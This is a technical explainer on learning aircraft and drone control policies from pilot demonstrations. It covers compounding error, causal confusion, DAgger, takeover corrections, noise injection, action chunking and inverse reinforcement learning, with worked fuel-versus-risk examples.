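A clone can be useful without controlling the aircraft, if it predicts a pilot's actions well. *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (Guevarra, Das and colleagues) proposes a training system in which a clone learns manoeuvres from flight instructors. The system then uses the clone's decisions to detect students' errors. The clone's advice will be least reliable when a student has strayed into a state that no instructor demonstrated.

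### Why a good prediction may not fly

The Brazilian scores come from an offline test. The program predicts a command for each state in the pilot's recorded flight, but its predictions never move the aircraft, so an error in one frame doesn't change the next. In a closed-loop test, the program's commands control the aircraft and therefore affect the states it receives next. In the summary of their work, Dantas and colleagues report only offline scores for the clones, and no flight in which a clone controlled the simulated F-16.

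A cloned policy can do well in offline tests and still fail in closed loop. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a small drone through simulated forests using a camera that also measured distance. The expert was a computer planner with a full map of the trees, and it supplied about 5.5 million frames of training data. Offline, the clone's typical error was only 0.02 metres per second. In closed loop, it completed none of its 60 missions, crashing in about half and running out of time in the rest.

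One of the clone's inputs was the last command it had sent, and it had learned to repeat that command while ignoring the trees and its destination. Repeating the command was nearly always right because the expert's commands changed so little from one frame to the next. Lee exposed the clone's reliance on its last command by replacing one input at a time with its value from another moment. Replacing the last command changed the clone's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the destination changed it by 0.01.

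Lee then trained a version without the last command. This version copied the drone's measured speed instead and also failed all 60 missions, although its offline error was still only 0.04 metres per second. More frames of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the shortcut fitted the expert's flights almost perfectly.

The controls stay still for most of a flight, so a program can predict a pilot's inputs accurately without learning when to move them. In Camacho and Brazdil's recordings, moments with no change outnumbered changes by 36 to 1. A program that always predicted "no change" would have been right 97% of the time but would never have moved the controls. Camacho and Brazdil therefore trained the first stage of the clone on equal numbers of both. Sammut and colleagues had earlier avoided the problem by recording an event only when someone moved a control, and by leaving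 each control's own setting out of the inputs to the decision tree that predicted it.

Camacho and Brazdil's results also show that a clone can fly well despite poor offline scores. Their C4.5 trees wrongly predicted whether to move the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, in 39% of test cases, and whether to move the elevator in 42%. Yet the C4.5 clone flew all 90 turns without crashing. A slightly late correction counts as an error offline, but it may make little difference in flight because the clone soon gets another chance.

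A third clone, made of logical rules with linear equations, scored about as well as the CART clone offline, or slightly better, but it could not fly all 90 turns. The researchers blamed the equations, which could produce very large control movements when the aircraft was further from its target than it had been in training.

Similar surprises occur outside aviation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained clones to control simulated robot arms and tracked their loss on recordings kept out of training. This loss eventually began to rise, which normally means that the program has started to memorise its examples and training should stop. But with further training the arms generally performed as well or better, and they did substantially better at the end than at the point of lowest loss. Park and Levine suggest that a clone that sticks closely to the nearest recorded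 movement may stay in states similar to those in its training recordings, though they haven't confirmed this.

An offline score is still useful because it takes little effort to obtain, puts no aircraft at risk, and can reveal inadequate inputs, as it did for the Brazilian MLP with seven readings. But it isn't enough to establish whether a policy is fit to fly. In particular, the GRU's advantage over the MLP may come from inferring speeds that the instruments didn't report, or partly from continuing whatever the aircraft was already doing. A few hundred simulated flights from varied starting points would help distinguish these explanations.

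### Adding reinforcement learning

A clone can also serve as a starting point for reinforcement learning. It already flies roughly like a pilot and only has to improve, whereas a policy that starts from nothing must try many bad actions before it finds a good one. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in simulated air combat in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, on the grounds that policies learned from a fixed set of recordings cope badly with change and that trial and error alone is too slow.

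Sever, Demir and colleagues tested the combination on two aerobatic manoeuvres in *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024). In a split-S, the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through a descending half-loop. A chandelle is a steep climbing turn that reverses direction. The team had few flights by expert pilots, so they used a conventional controller to reproduce the roll, pitch and yaw rates from those flights in an F-16 simulator at various speeds and altitudes. This produced 56 flights and 39,480 samples. The clone therefore learned the controller's control movements rather than the pilots', although the shape of each manoeuvre came from the pilots.

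The plain clone, trained on mean squared error, drifted away from the intended path when flown in closed loop. Two more rounds of training, in which the controller corrected the clone as it flew, cut the squared error in the rotation rates from 0.154 to 0.011 for the split-S and from 0.015 to 0.005 for the chandelle.

The researchers then adapted the clone to a different simulated aircraft. They froze about 90% of the network's adjustable numbers and retrained the rest on a single demonstration of 669 samples. The clone flew both manoeuvres at the speed and altitude of that demonstration. When they made the aircraft heavier, the clone began both manoeuvres smoothly but failed to complete either.

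Reinforcement learning fixed this without new demonstrations. The researchers left the clone unchanged and trained a second policy to adjust its commands:

command = clone's command + 0.1 × second policy's command

The factor of 0.1 kept the adjustments small. The reward for each time step Δ*t* was

*R* = Δ*t* − Δ*t*(Δ*P* + Δ*Q* + Δ*R*ᵧ)

where Δ*P*, Δ*Q* and Δ*R*ᵧ are the differences from the pilot's rates of roll, pitch and yaw. The second policy therefore earned more by staying close to the pilot's manoeuvre for longer, and the simulation stopped if it strayed too far. After one to two hours of training, the combination completed both manoeuvres in the heavier aircraft. The evidence consists of simulated flight paths, with no success rate over many attempts, so it shows that the repair can work but not how reliably.

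Engineers can also use the pilot's flight only to define the reward, without cloning the pilot's actions. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, a team at Turkish Aerospace turned one test-pilot recording of each manoeuvre into a moving target for roll angle, flight-path angle, heading and speed. A policy earned reward for staying close to the target and lost reward for jerky control movements. It could find its own control inputs, which is useful because a heavier or less powerful aircraft needs different stick movements to follow the same path.

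The team reports similar success in learning 27 more paths created by pilots. But starting a manoeuvre at a different altitude from the one used in training distorted the result if the manoeuvre normally stays near one altitude, as a barrel roll does. The loop was less distorted because the aircraft passes through many altitudes during it. Reinforcement learning therefore still needs varied experience, though a simulator can supply it without more of the pilot's time.

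In both projects, the reward measured closeness to a pilot's flight. That works for a manoeuvre, where the pilot's path is a reasonable definition of success. For a judgement such as the choice between the two routes, copying the path would only reproduce the pilot's decision. Engineers would have to add fuel and danger to the reward themselves to improve on that decision. If they subtract one point per kilogram of fuel and 10,000 points for a lost aircraft, the direct route scores −1,200 on average and the detour −1,450. Training on this reward would teach a clone that had correctly learned the expert's detour to take the direct route instead, because the engineers' penalty for losing the aircraft is smaller than the expert's decision implied.

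## Why a copied policy fails outside the recorded flights, and how pilots can correct it

When a cloned policy flies the aircraft, its own actions determine which states it encounters next. If it banks slightly too little in a turn, the aircraft drifts wide of every recorded path and leaves the demonstrated range, which is the set of states that the pilots' recordings cover. The policy's next error is then likely to carry the aircraft further out. This growth of small imitation errors, as each one takes the aircraft further from the demonstrated range, is called compounding error.

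### What one mistake in a thousand can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Divide a flight into *T* steps, and give each step a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average chance per step that the copy picks a different action from the expert, measured along the expert's own flights. Then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²ε

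A ten-minute flight with one decision a second has 600 steps. If the copy makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, ε is 0.001, and the extra cost can be as high as 600 × 600 × 0.001 = 360. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be 600 × 0.001 = 0.6.

360 is the worst case. Because ε is an average over the whole flight, the mistakes could all fall on the first step. The copy would then get that step wrong in 60% of flights, never recover, and incur the full cost of 600 steps each time. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems are this bad. If the same mistakes were spread evenly over the flight, and the copy still never recovered from one, the extra cost would be about 150. It would be far lower for an aircraft that settles back on course within a few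 seconds.

### Why a control stick is harder to copy than a yes or no

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice such as "direct" or "detour" but is little use for a control stick. If the pilot moves the stick 2 degrees and the clone moves it 2.01, the clone's action counts as wrong, so even an excellent clone would have an ε close to 1. With continuous controls, the size of each error matters, and so does whether it grows.

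Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in strongly stable systems. In these systems, the effect of a disturbance to the state or the controls dies away exponentially, whether the system is left alone or the expert is in control. They built a family of such systems and showed that no learner of the usual kind can do well on all of them. On at least one, the copy's error in operation is larger than the achievable error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows as 1.05ᵀ, where T is the number of steps, until the error in operation reaches its maximum. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000.

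The trouble comes from a direction of movement that the recordings never show. Imagine an expert so precise that the aircraft never strays sideways. The learner can't see how the expert would correct a sideways deviation or how the aircraft would respond, so two quite different aircraft could have produced the same recordings. With one choice of the numbers in the proof, each step multiplies a sideways deviation as follows:

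- aircraft A: by 1.4 + *a*
- aircraft B: by −0.9 + *a*

Here *a* is the strength of the copy's reaction to the deviation. The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so *a* must be between −2.4 and −0.4 for aircraft A and between −0.1 and 1.9 for aircraft B. These ranges don't overlap, so any choice of *a* makes small deviations grow in at least one of them. Aircraft A would settle if left alone, because its sideways motion is linked to its other motion in a way that damps both. The expert's actions cancel that link, and a faithful copy cancels it too.

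The proof covers policies that are smooth (similar states get similar actions), respond only to the current state, and have the same randomness, if any, in every state. An ordinary clone trained on squared error is one example. The same limit applies to policies trained by other methods, including inverse reinforcement learning, if the learner can't practise on the real system. A policy that has a memory or switches abruptly between actions can avoid the limit in this particular construction.

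Simchowitz and colleagues also trained clones on a simulation of their system. As training went on, the clones' error on held-out demonstrations fell, but their error when controlling the system rose. Random control inputs worked better than any of the learned policies because the system was stable without active control. They designed the system to be hard, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary clones fail.

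Unstable dynamics are worse because a deviation grows unless the policy corrects it in the right direction, and recordings of near-perfect flying may not show that direction. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error can then grow as 2ᵀ for every kind of policy, including those with memory. Some fighters, such as the F-16, are unstable by design, but a flight-control computer steadies them. A clone that moves the stick therefore controls the stabilized aircraft, which is much easier than moving the control surfaces directly.

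Plain cloning works on what the researchers call well-spread data, where the demonstrated states vary enough in every direction, provided the expert can recover from disturbances. The error then grows only modestly with the length of the task. Such recordings contain small deviations of every kind along with the pilot's corrections, so a policy that copies them also learns to correct itself. Slightly untidy flying may therefore be better training data than perfect flying. The 30 climb-and-dive flights that Dantas and colleagues recorded from one starting point are close to the opposite of well spread.

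### How far knowledge of the aircraft helps

The exponential result depends on the dynamics being unknown, so that the learner could have either aircraft A or aircraft B. Simchowitz and colleagues note that engineers who knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable, although the search might take a lot of computing. Aircraft builders come close to knowing the dynamics, so 1.05ᵀ is not a forecast for aircraft. They have wind tunnels, flight tests and good simulators, and they can discard a clone that diverges in the simulator before it flies.

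Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* that any model of an aircraft is imperfect, even one based on wind-tunnel tests of scale models, and that real aircraft also meet disturbances such as gusts. Either model errors or disturbances can push an aircraft outside the demonstrated range, even if the policy copies the expert perfectly. Sever and colleagues' clone had this problem in the heavier aircraft.

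Gahlawat and colleagues deal with the two problems separately. During training, they penalise most heavily the imitation errors that would grow most in flight. A second controller beneath the policy then counteracts differences between the real aircraft and the model. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add safety constraints to the same approach and apply it to an unmanned aircraft that must avoid unsafe regions.

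Even an ordinary low-level controller affects how errors grow. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026), the same errors in a clone's commands lead to larger position errors when the controller is stiff and lightly damped than when it is softer and well damped. Engineers who choose the controller by the clone's offline score alone could therefore pick the wrong one.

All this knowledge is about the airframe. A pilot's judgement depends on things that wind tunnel tests can't be used to predict, such as where a storm will be in twenty minutes or whether the alternate airport will have room. A copy of that judgement can fail at the first decision, before any small errors have accumulated.

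### The detour with too little fuel

In the invented choice between two routes, the expert had 3,000 kg of fuel and flew around the storm. Suppose engineers train a policy to copy the expert on many flights like this one, all with ample fuel, and the policy then meets the same storm with only 1,500 kg aboard. The required reserve on landing is 300 kg.

| Route | Fuel burnt | Left from 3,000 kg | Left from 1,500 kg |
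|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 500 kg |
| Detour | 1,400 kg | 1,600 kg | 100 kg |

The copy takes the detour, as it always has, and lands with 100 kg.

The copy received the fuel quantity as an input, but the pilots' choice never varied with it, so training did not teach the copy to use it. "Always take the detour" and "take the detour if it leaves at least 300 kg of fuel" fit the recordings equally well. Testing the copy on more flights by the same pilots would not distinguish the two rules, because those flights also had plenty of fuel. The pilots knew the second rule from their training and the regulations, but fuel was never low enough on the recorded flights for the rule to change their choice.

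A network also produces an action for every state it receives, and ordinary cloning gives it no way to withhold one when the state is unfamiliar. A separate run-time monitor could veto this detour, since the required reserve is specified as a number. A person or another system would still have to choose between flying direct at a 2% risk, turning back and landing somewhere else.

Compounding error could also put a copied policy in a situation missing from the recordings. A policy that flew a little too wide around three storms would reach the fourth with less fuel than any recorded pilot had. Each turn might look like a reasonable imitation, and the shortage would show only at the end.

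### Learning the wrong cue

A clone can also fail by relying on irrelevant information. Suppose the recordings include the position of the seat-belt sign switch, and the crews always switched on the sign just before turning away from a storm. The clone can predict the turn from either the weather radar or the switch, and the switch is much easier to read. A clone that learned to rely on the switch would do very well on held-out flights. But when it flew alone, with nobody to operate the switch, it would continue into the storm.

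This is causal confusion: the policy copies a cue that merely accompanies the pilot's action. A little algebra shows why more flights of the same kind don't help. Let *s* be 1 when there is a storm ahead and *b* be 1 when the sign is on, and suppose the clone's tendency to turn is

turn = *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*b*

If *s* and *b* are always equal in the recordings, any two weights that add up to 1 fit them perfectly. The clone may put all the weight on the storm, all of it on the sign, or half on each. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl.

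*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) described the problem as fundamental to imitation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* explains the classic example, which comes from driving. A hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on a dashboard light. Drivers usually brake for more than an instant, so the light predicts braking in the next moment well. A clone that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is already on, which doesn't help it decide when to start braking.

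Lee's forest drone failed in the same way when it learned to repeat its last command. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and finds it widespread among policies that receive a history of observations. This complicates cloning a pilot, because a history can also supply useful information. Lee found that deleting the suspected input may not be enough to fix the problem.

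Changing the mix of demonstrations can work better. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if something did. In the training data, the horizontal pulls tended to occur in front of a white background. When the researchers tested the robot in front of that background, it often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. They then used a method from *CUPID* (2025) to estimate which demonstrations were causing the failures, and it identified the horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the success rate rose to 84%.

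This kind of repair needs some recordings in which one cue appears without the other. If every crew in the data set used the seat-belt sign in the same way, reweighting their flights could not separate the sign from the storm. Engineers would need other evidence, such as a record of where the pilot was looking. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recorded human gaze during training to steer a clone towards the parts of an image that people looked at. An eye tracker could show that a pilot studied the radar before turning, but not what the pilot concluded from it.

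Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. They write that each known case has so far needed its own fix, and that the only general remedy, asking the expert again, is expensive.

### Letting the copy fly while the pilot corrects it

The best-known way of asking the pilot again is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, including Bagnell, then tried it on a real aircraft. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), they taught a 420-gram drone to fly through woodland with a single cheap camera. The drone held a constant height and forward speed, and the policy only had to steer left or right around the trees.

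Plain cloning failed because the recordings lacked the hard turns that the clone most needed to learn, which the skilled human pilot never had to make. The pilot saw trees coming and moved aside early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees safely to one side. The clone was less accurate and sometimes headed directly for a tree, closer than the pilot had ever been, and then needed a hard turn to avoid it.

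DAgger puts the missing states into the data by letting the copy make its own mistakes:

1. The pilot flies the drone, and the engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy flies the drone. The pilot watches the camera picture and moves a joystick as if in control. The computer records these commands but does not carry them out.
3. The engineers add the new pairs of state and action to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
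4. They repeat the second and third steps and keep the policy that best matches the pilot on the states it reaches itself.

The purpose is to measure and reduce mistakes on the copy's own flights, where they matter. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved that if ε is measured on those flights, and one mistake adds at most *u* to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε. With ε still at 0.001 and *u* at 5, the bound is 5 × 600 × 0.001 = 3, compared with 360 before. However, the expert can't put every mistake right. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

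In theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the length of the task. The forest team did three. In indoor tests among artificial trees, the drone collided on one of the 11 layouts after the first and second rounds, but got through all of them without help after the third.

After one round outdoors, the drone sometimes flew into large trees in the middle of its camera image. By the third round this was rare, and most of the remaining failures involved thin branches and leaves, or trees outside the camera's narrow view. The drone hit trees outside its view when it turned to avoid a new tree and could no longer see the one it had just passed. More labels from the pilot would not fix this, because the policy had hardly any memory of what it had seen. In dense forest, the drone also did slightly worse after the second round than after the first.

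The team reported that the drone avoided more than 680 trees over 3.4 km, a total from separate flights, including the training flights. In the dense forest, the final policy flew about 40 m on average before a failure of any kind, compared with about 80 m for the human pilot. In a park with fewer trees, it flew about 50 m, while the pilot flew more than 220 m without hitting anything. The corrections worked, since the drone learned turns that the first recordings lacked, but it still did not fly as well as the pilot.

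The pilot found the second step surprisingly difficult. It was easy to judge whether the drone should go left or right, but hard to judge how far to push the joystick, because the drone didn't respond to it. A pilot normally moves the stick, sees the effect and adjusts. Without that feedback, the pilot turned too hard, and the policy began to learn the exaggerated turns. The team reduced this problem by drawing a line on the screen to show roughly where the drone would go if it followed the joystick.

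Reaction time was another problem. When the drone swerved towards a tree, the pilot corrected it late, so the computer paired the correction with the wrong state. The team therefore let the pilot label recorded video at a third of its real speed. This is sensible for steering around trees, but it might not suit judgements made under pressure, because a pilot with three times as long to think may decide differently.

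A computer expert has neither difficulty, so Lee's 2026 experiment shows how well DAgger works with good labels. After one round of DAgger, the policy completed 38 of 180 test missions (21%), whereas the plain clone had completed none. The policies from two further rounds completed between 11% and 16%. Most missions still ended in a crash. The policies' typical error in the states they reached themselves was about 0.5 metres per second, far larger than the plain clone's error on the expert's flights.

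The results of the training flights looked much better. Over the three rounds, the share of successful training missions rose from 74% to 94%, but the expert was flying part of the time. An engineer who saw only those figures would have thought the policy was nearly ready.

### Taking over instead of giving advice

Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, criticized DAgger because the expert must label every new state and must do so without feeling the aircraft respond. In their version, the policy flies the drone between rows of trees. The pilot takes control whenever the drone seems to be heading into danger, and hands it back once it is safe. Only the moments flown by the pilot go into the training data.

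The pilot quickly needed to correct the policy less. The pilot supplied 23,557 samples in the first demonstrations, then 5,193, 2,507 and 630 in the next three rounds. After those rounds, the pilot was intervening less than 10% of the time on average. The policy flew along a row in a new walnut orchard without help. In a new almond orchard, with narrower rows and denser leaves, the pilot had to step in at some of the protruding branches.

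Wei and colleagues had to restrict the pilot to get these results. A pilot with full control might avoid branches by climbing above the trees or by slowing almost to a stop, and this mixture of strategies interfered with the training. The researchers therefore fixed the height and speed and let the pilot correct only the heading, which made the data consistent by removing most of the pilot's judgement from it.

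Whether and when a pilot intervenes also depends on what that pilot considers dangerous. A nervous pilot takes over early and teaches the policy to keep well clear of obstacles, while a relaxed one lets it pass close to a branch, so no correction is recorded. Policies trained by different pilots could therefore end up with different safety margins that nobody chose. The method also discards the moments just before a takeover, when the policy was going wrong and the pilot had not yet acted.

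Takeovers can also produce causal confusion. Engineers may want to leave the original policy unchanged and train a small second network to add corrections to it. This network learns to predict the operator's action minus the original policy's action. Guo and colleagues proved that if it also receives the original action as an input, its task becomes identical to cloning the operator from scratch. It can cancel the original action exactly, and must then learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of takeovers. Collecting more data does not remove this problem. The remedy is to withhold the original action from the second network. On a real robot plugging a connector into a socket, their version raised the success rate from 10% to 53% with two hours of human data.

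*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that robots trained with human takeovers could still get stuck in loops, such as repeatedly lining up a part before inserting it. This happened when the human experts' actions depended on what they had done earlier, which the robots could not infer from the current state. A pilot who has already tried one approach and is deciding whether to try another is in much the same position as those experts.

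### Disturbing the pilot's flight, and acting in blocks

DAgger and takeovers both require repeated help from an expert. Gahlawat and colleagues think this is often prohibitively expensive for safety-critical systems, if it is possible at all. Two other fixes don't require the expert to return.

The first method is to add noise while the expert is flying. A computer between the stick and the control surfaces adds small random movements, so the aircraft keeps wandering slightly off course and the pilot keeps bringing it back. The recording stores the pilot's command without the noise. A single set of flights can then include the small corrections that a perfect flight would lack.

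Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that disturbing the expert's flights with noise can prevent exponential growth in error even when the dynamics are unstable, provided they are smooth and the expert can recover from disturbances. They recommend disturbing only some of the flights, because the noise shifts the average path and a policy trained only on disturbed flights would learn the shifted path. In simulated running and walking tasks, the method performed about as well as DAgger or better.

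Those experts were computer programs that responded to every disturbance at once. A human pilot reacts with a delay, so some of the recorded corrections would be responses to disturbances that had already passed. The noise must also be small enough to be safe, so it adds data only for states close to the pilot's path. Adding noise to the controls in a flight with 3,000 kg of fuel cannot produce data for one with 1,500 kg.

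In the second repair, action chunking, the policy observes the state once, predicts the next several actions and carries them all out before observing again. This can help in a system that is stable without feedback. A policy that reacts to every small deviation may keep making it worse, whereas one that stops reacting for a moment gives the deviation time to die away. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in such systems, fairly short blocks of actions keep the error in flight within a fixed multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. This protection requires the policy to carry out the whole block, so predicting five actions and using only the first does not provide it.

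Researchers disagree about how much of the practical benefit comes from this effect. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that a policy that simply responds to each state after a delay gets the same theoretical reduction in compounding error. The autopilots in *Learning to Fly* had such a delay built in. In the experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, compounding error strongly influenced the best block length when there were only 100 demonstrations. With more data, it mattered less than whether the expert's actions depended on the past.

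For an aircraft, the condition about stability matters most. A clone can probably act in short blocks if it sends heading and height commands to a good autopilot, but it can't if it moves the control surfaces of an unstable aircraft, because a deviation would grow before the policy received its next observation. Even a stable aircraft may meet a gust or another aircraft in the middle of a block.

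### Why dangerous states are the hardest to label

DAgger needs the expert's advice in whatever states the copy reaches, including those just before a crash. In the forest flights, the pilot took over or forced a landing when a collision was close, so the training data covered only states the pilot considered safe. Ross and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantee still holds if it is possible to learn a policy that stays within the safe region. But if a gust pushes the drone out of that region, the policy has no examples to follow. The team was risking only a small drone on a tether, whereas nobody would let a half-trained policy fly an airliner towards a storm to collect the captain's advice.

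A simulator is the obvious place to collect such labels because it removes the physical risk, but it has weaknesses in the states that matter most. Engineers have less flight data for checking how accurately it simulates an aircraft that is close to a stall or badly iced up. Pilots also know that nobody can get hurt, so they may accept risks in the simulator that they would never accept in the air.

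Pilots also have the least time to choose a good label in dangerous states. A half-second delay can be harmless when labelling a calm cruise, but it makes the label wrong when a collision is half a second away. Some states have no good label because every available action leads to an accident, and the decision that could have prevented it came several minutes earlier. Labelling these states teaches the policy very little about how to avoid reaching them.

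Judgements are easier to label than control movements in one respect, because it takes little effort to describe an aircraft with 1,500 kg of fuel and a storm ahead and ask fifty captains what they would do. Engineers could run a copy through thousands of simulated combinations of fuel and weather, pick out the choices that look odd, and ask pilots about those cases. This would apply DAgger to decisions, and it would quickly expose a copy that lands with 100 kg of fuel.

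The captains would agree that the detour is wrong, but they might well disagree about what to do instead. Some would fly direct and land with 500 kg, accepting a 2% chance of losing the aircraft. Others would turn back, and several would say that they would never have let the fuel get so low. Few would have been in that position before, so their answers would be informed guesses. An engineer could train the copy on the majority view, but the votes would not show how each captain had weighed the fuel against the danger.

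## Inferring the weights behind a pilot's choices

An engineer planning for a storm that no pilot has faced needs to know how much fuel pilots would burn to avoid a given amount of danger. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates this from pilots' choices by looking for a reward function under which those choices would be the best available.

Suppose the storm in the two-route example weakens, so that the risk of losing the aircraft is 0.6% on the direct route and still 0.5% on the detour. A clone trained on strong storms may well still fly the detour. A planner that had the pilots' weights could compare the detour's extra 400 kg of fuel with its 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, and might well fly direct.

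A pilot's priorities may also still apply when the aircraft changes, for example through the extra weight that made Sever and colleagues' clone fail. Nigam and colleagues argue that reward functions transfer to changed conditions better than policies do.

The studies in their survey give this argument mixed support. In a study of path planning for drones, inverse reinforcement learning did better than cloning when the system had errors or the expert data was incomplete. Cloning did better in a study of the programmes that hold flights on the ground when an airport is overloaded. This may be because a clone learns to predict decisions directly, which helps when new cases resemble those it was trained on.

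### Adjusting the weights until the flights match

Most methods follow the same loop:

1. Choose the features, which are the quantities that might matter to the pilot. For a route, they could be fuel burnt, chance of loss, flight time and smoothness.
2. Guess a weight for each feature. The weighted sum of the features is the reward function.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights, usually by reinforcement learning in a simulator.
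4. Compare the features of that policy's flights with those of the pilot's flights.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and go back to step 3.

For the choice between two routes, in which the expert took the detour, the features can be fuel burnt and the chance of losing the aircraft. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no decision, so the engineer can fix the penalty for fuel at one point per kilogram and adjust only the penalty for a lost aircraft.

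| Penalty for a lost aircraft | Score of direct route | Score of detour | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −1,200 | −1,450 | Direct |
| 20,000 | −1,400 | −1,500 | Direct |
| 30,000 | −1,600 | −1,550 | Detour |

With the first two guesses, the computed policy burns less fuel than the expert and takes more risk, so the engineer raises the penalty. The third guess reproduces the expert's choice and the loop stops, although any penalty above about 26,700 would also have reproduced that choice.

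With many flights, the comparison in step 4 uses averages. Write φ₁(τ), φ₂(τ) and so on for the features of a flight τ, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for their weights. The reward for the flight is

*R*(τ) = *w*₁φ₁(τ) + *w*₂φ₂(τ) + …

Feature matching means finding weights whose best policy π has the same average features as the expert:

E[φ(τ)] under π = E[φ(τ)] under the expert

The reward is a weighted sum of features, so a policy that on average burns as much fuel and runs as much risk as the pilot earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. An engineer who only wants a policy as good as the pilot's therefore doesn't need to find the right weights, provided that the list of features is complete.

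If the list of factors is incomplete, the weights can be misleading. For example, a detour takes more time and burns more fuel, so if the engineer leaves out flight time, a pilot who hates being late will look like one who hates burning fuel.

Missing features also limit how far the weights carry over. In the earlier example, a clone flew the detour with only 1,500 kg of fuel aboard and landed below the required reserve. The reward function in the table would lead to the same mistake, because the detour burns 1,400 kg and carries a 0.5% risk however much fuel is aboard. The engineer could add a feature for landing below the reserve, but none of the recorded pilots came close to doing so, so their flights don't show how large its weight should be. The engineer would have to set that weight by hand or make the reserve a fixed limit.

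The loop can also take a lot of computing. Finding the better of two routes is trivial, but finding the best policy for a simulated aircraft may take hours, and the computer has to repeat the search after every adjustment.

### Allowing for inconsistent pilots

A pilot who takes the detour nine times in ten causes trouble for this loop. Unless the two routes tie exactly, the best policy for any set of weights takes the same one every time. The maximum-entropy model solves this by making better flights more likely instead of certain:

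*P*(τ) = exp(*R*(τ)) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*) over all the flights the pilot could have made, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The name comes from the fact that, of all the probability distributions over flights with the same average features as the pilot's flights, this one has the highest entropy, −Σ *P*(τ) log *P*(τ), so it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

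Engineers fit the weights by making the recorded flights as probable as they can. The rule for adjusting each weight is simple:

change in *w*ₖ ∝ (pilots' average of φₖ) − (model's average of φₖ)

When the averages match, the adjustments stop. For example, suppose pilots met two kinds of storm, with the same fuel figures as before.

| Storm | Risk on direct route | Risk on detour | Share taking the detour |
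|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.0% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Weak | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50% |

The fitted weights are about −0.275 points for each 100 kg of fuel and −2.2 points for each percentage point of risk. In the strong storm, the detour loses 1.1 points from extra fuel and gains 3.3 points from lower risk. Its score is therefore 2.2 points higher than the direct flight's, and since exp(2.2) is about 9, the model predicts nine detours for each direct flight. In the weak storm, the extra fuel and the lower risk cancel out, and the pilots split evenly. Certain loss of the aircraft would lower the score by 220 points, the same as burning 80,000 kg of fuel.

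These weights also apply to routes that nobody has flown. If a detour burns an extra 800 kg of fuel and cuts the risk by one percentage point, the model again predicts an even split.

The weak storm supplies most of this information, because an even split among pilots shows where fuel and danger balance. If all the pilots had taken the detour in both storms, raising the penalty for loss would always have improved the fit, so no single value would have fit best. The model also treats the 10% who flew direct through the strong storm as random variation. They might instead be bold pilots who always fly direct, in which case the fitted weights would not match any pilot's.

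In *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019), Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy model to recordings of real landings at Seattle-Tacoma airport to learn which conditions air traffic controllers treat as unsafe.

### Bayesian and adversarial versions

Bayesian methods give a probability to each possible set of weights instead of picking one. They start from a prior, *P*(*w*), and update it with the recorded flights:

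*P*(*w* | flights) ∝ *P*(flights | *w*) × *P*(*w*)

Suppose an engineer thinks a pilot might consider losing the aircraft as bad as burning 10,000, 30,000 or 80,000 kg of fuel, with each value equally likely. The engineer then sees the pilot take one detour around the strong storm. If pilots are as consistent as in the fit above, the probabilities become 19%, 30% and 51%. The lowest value is now less likely but not ruled out. Seeing how much uncertainty remains helps an aircraft designer choose a cautious value.

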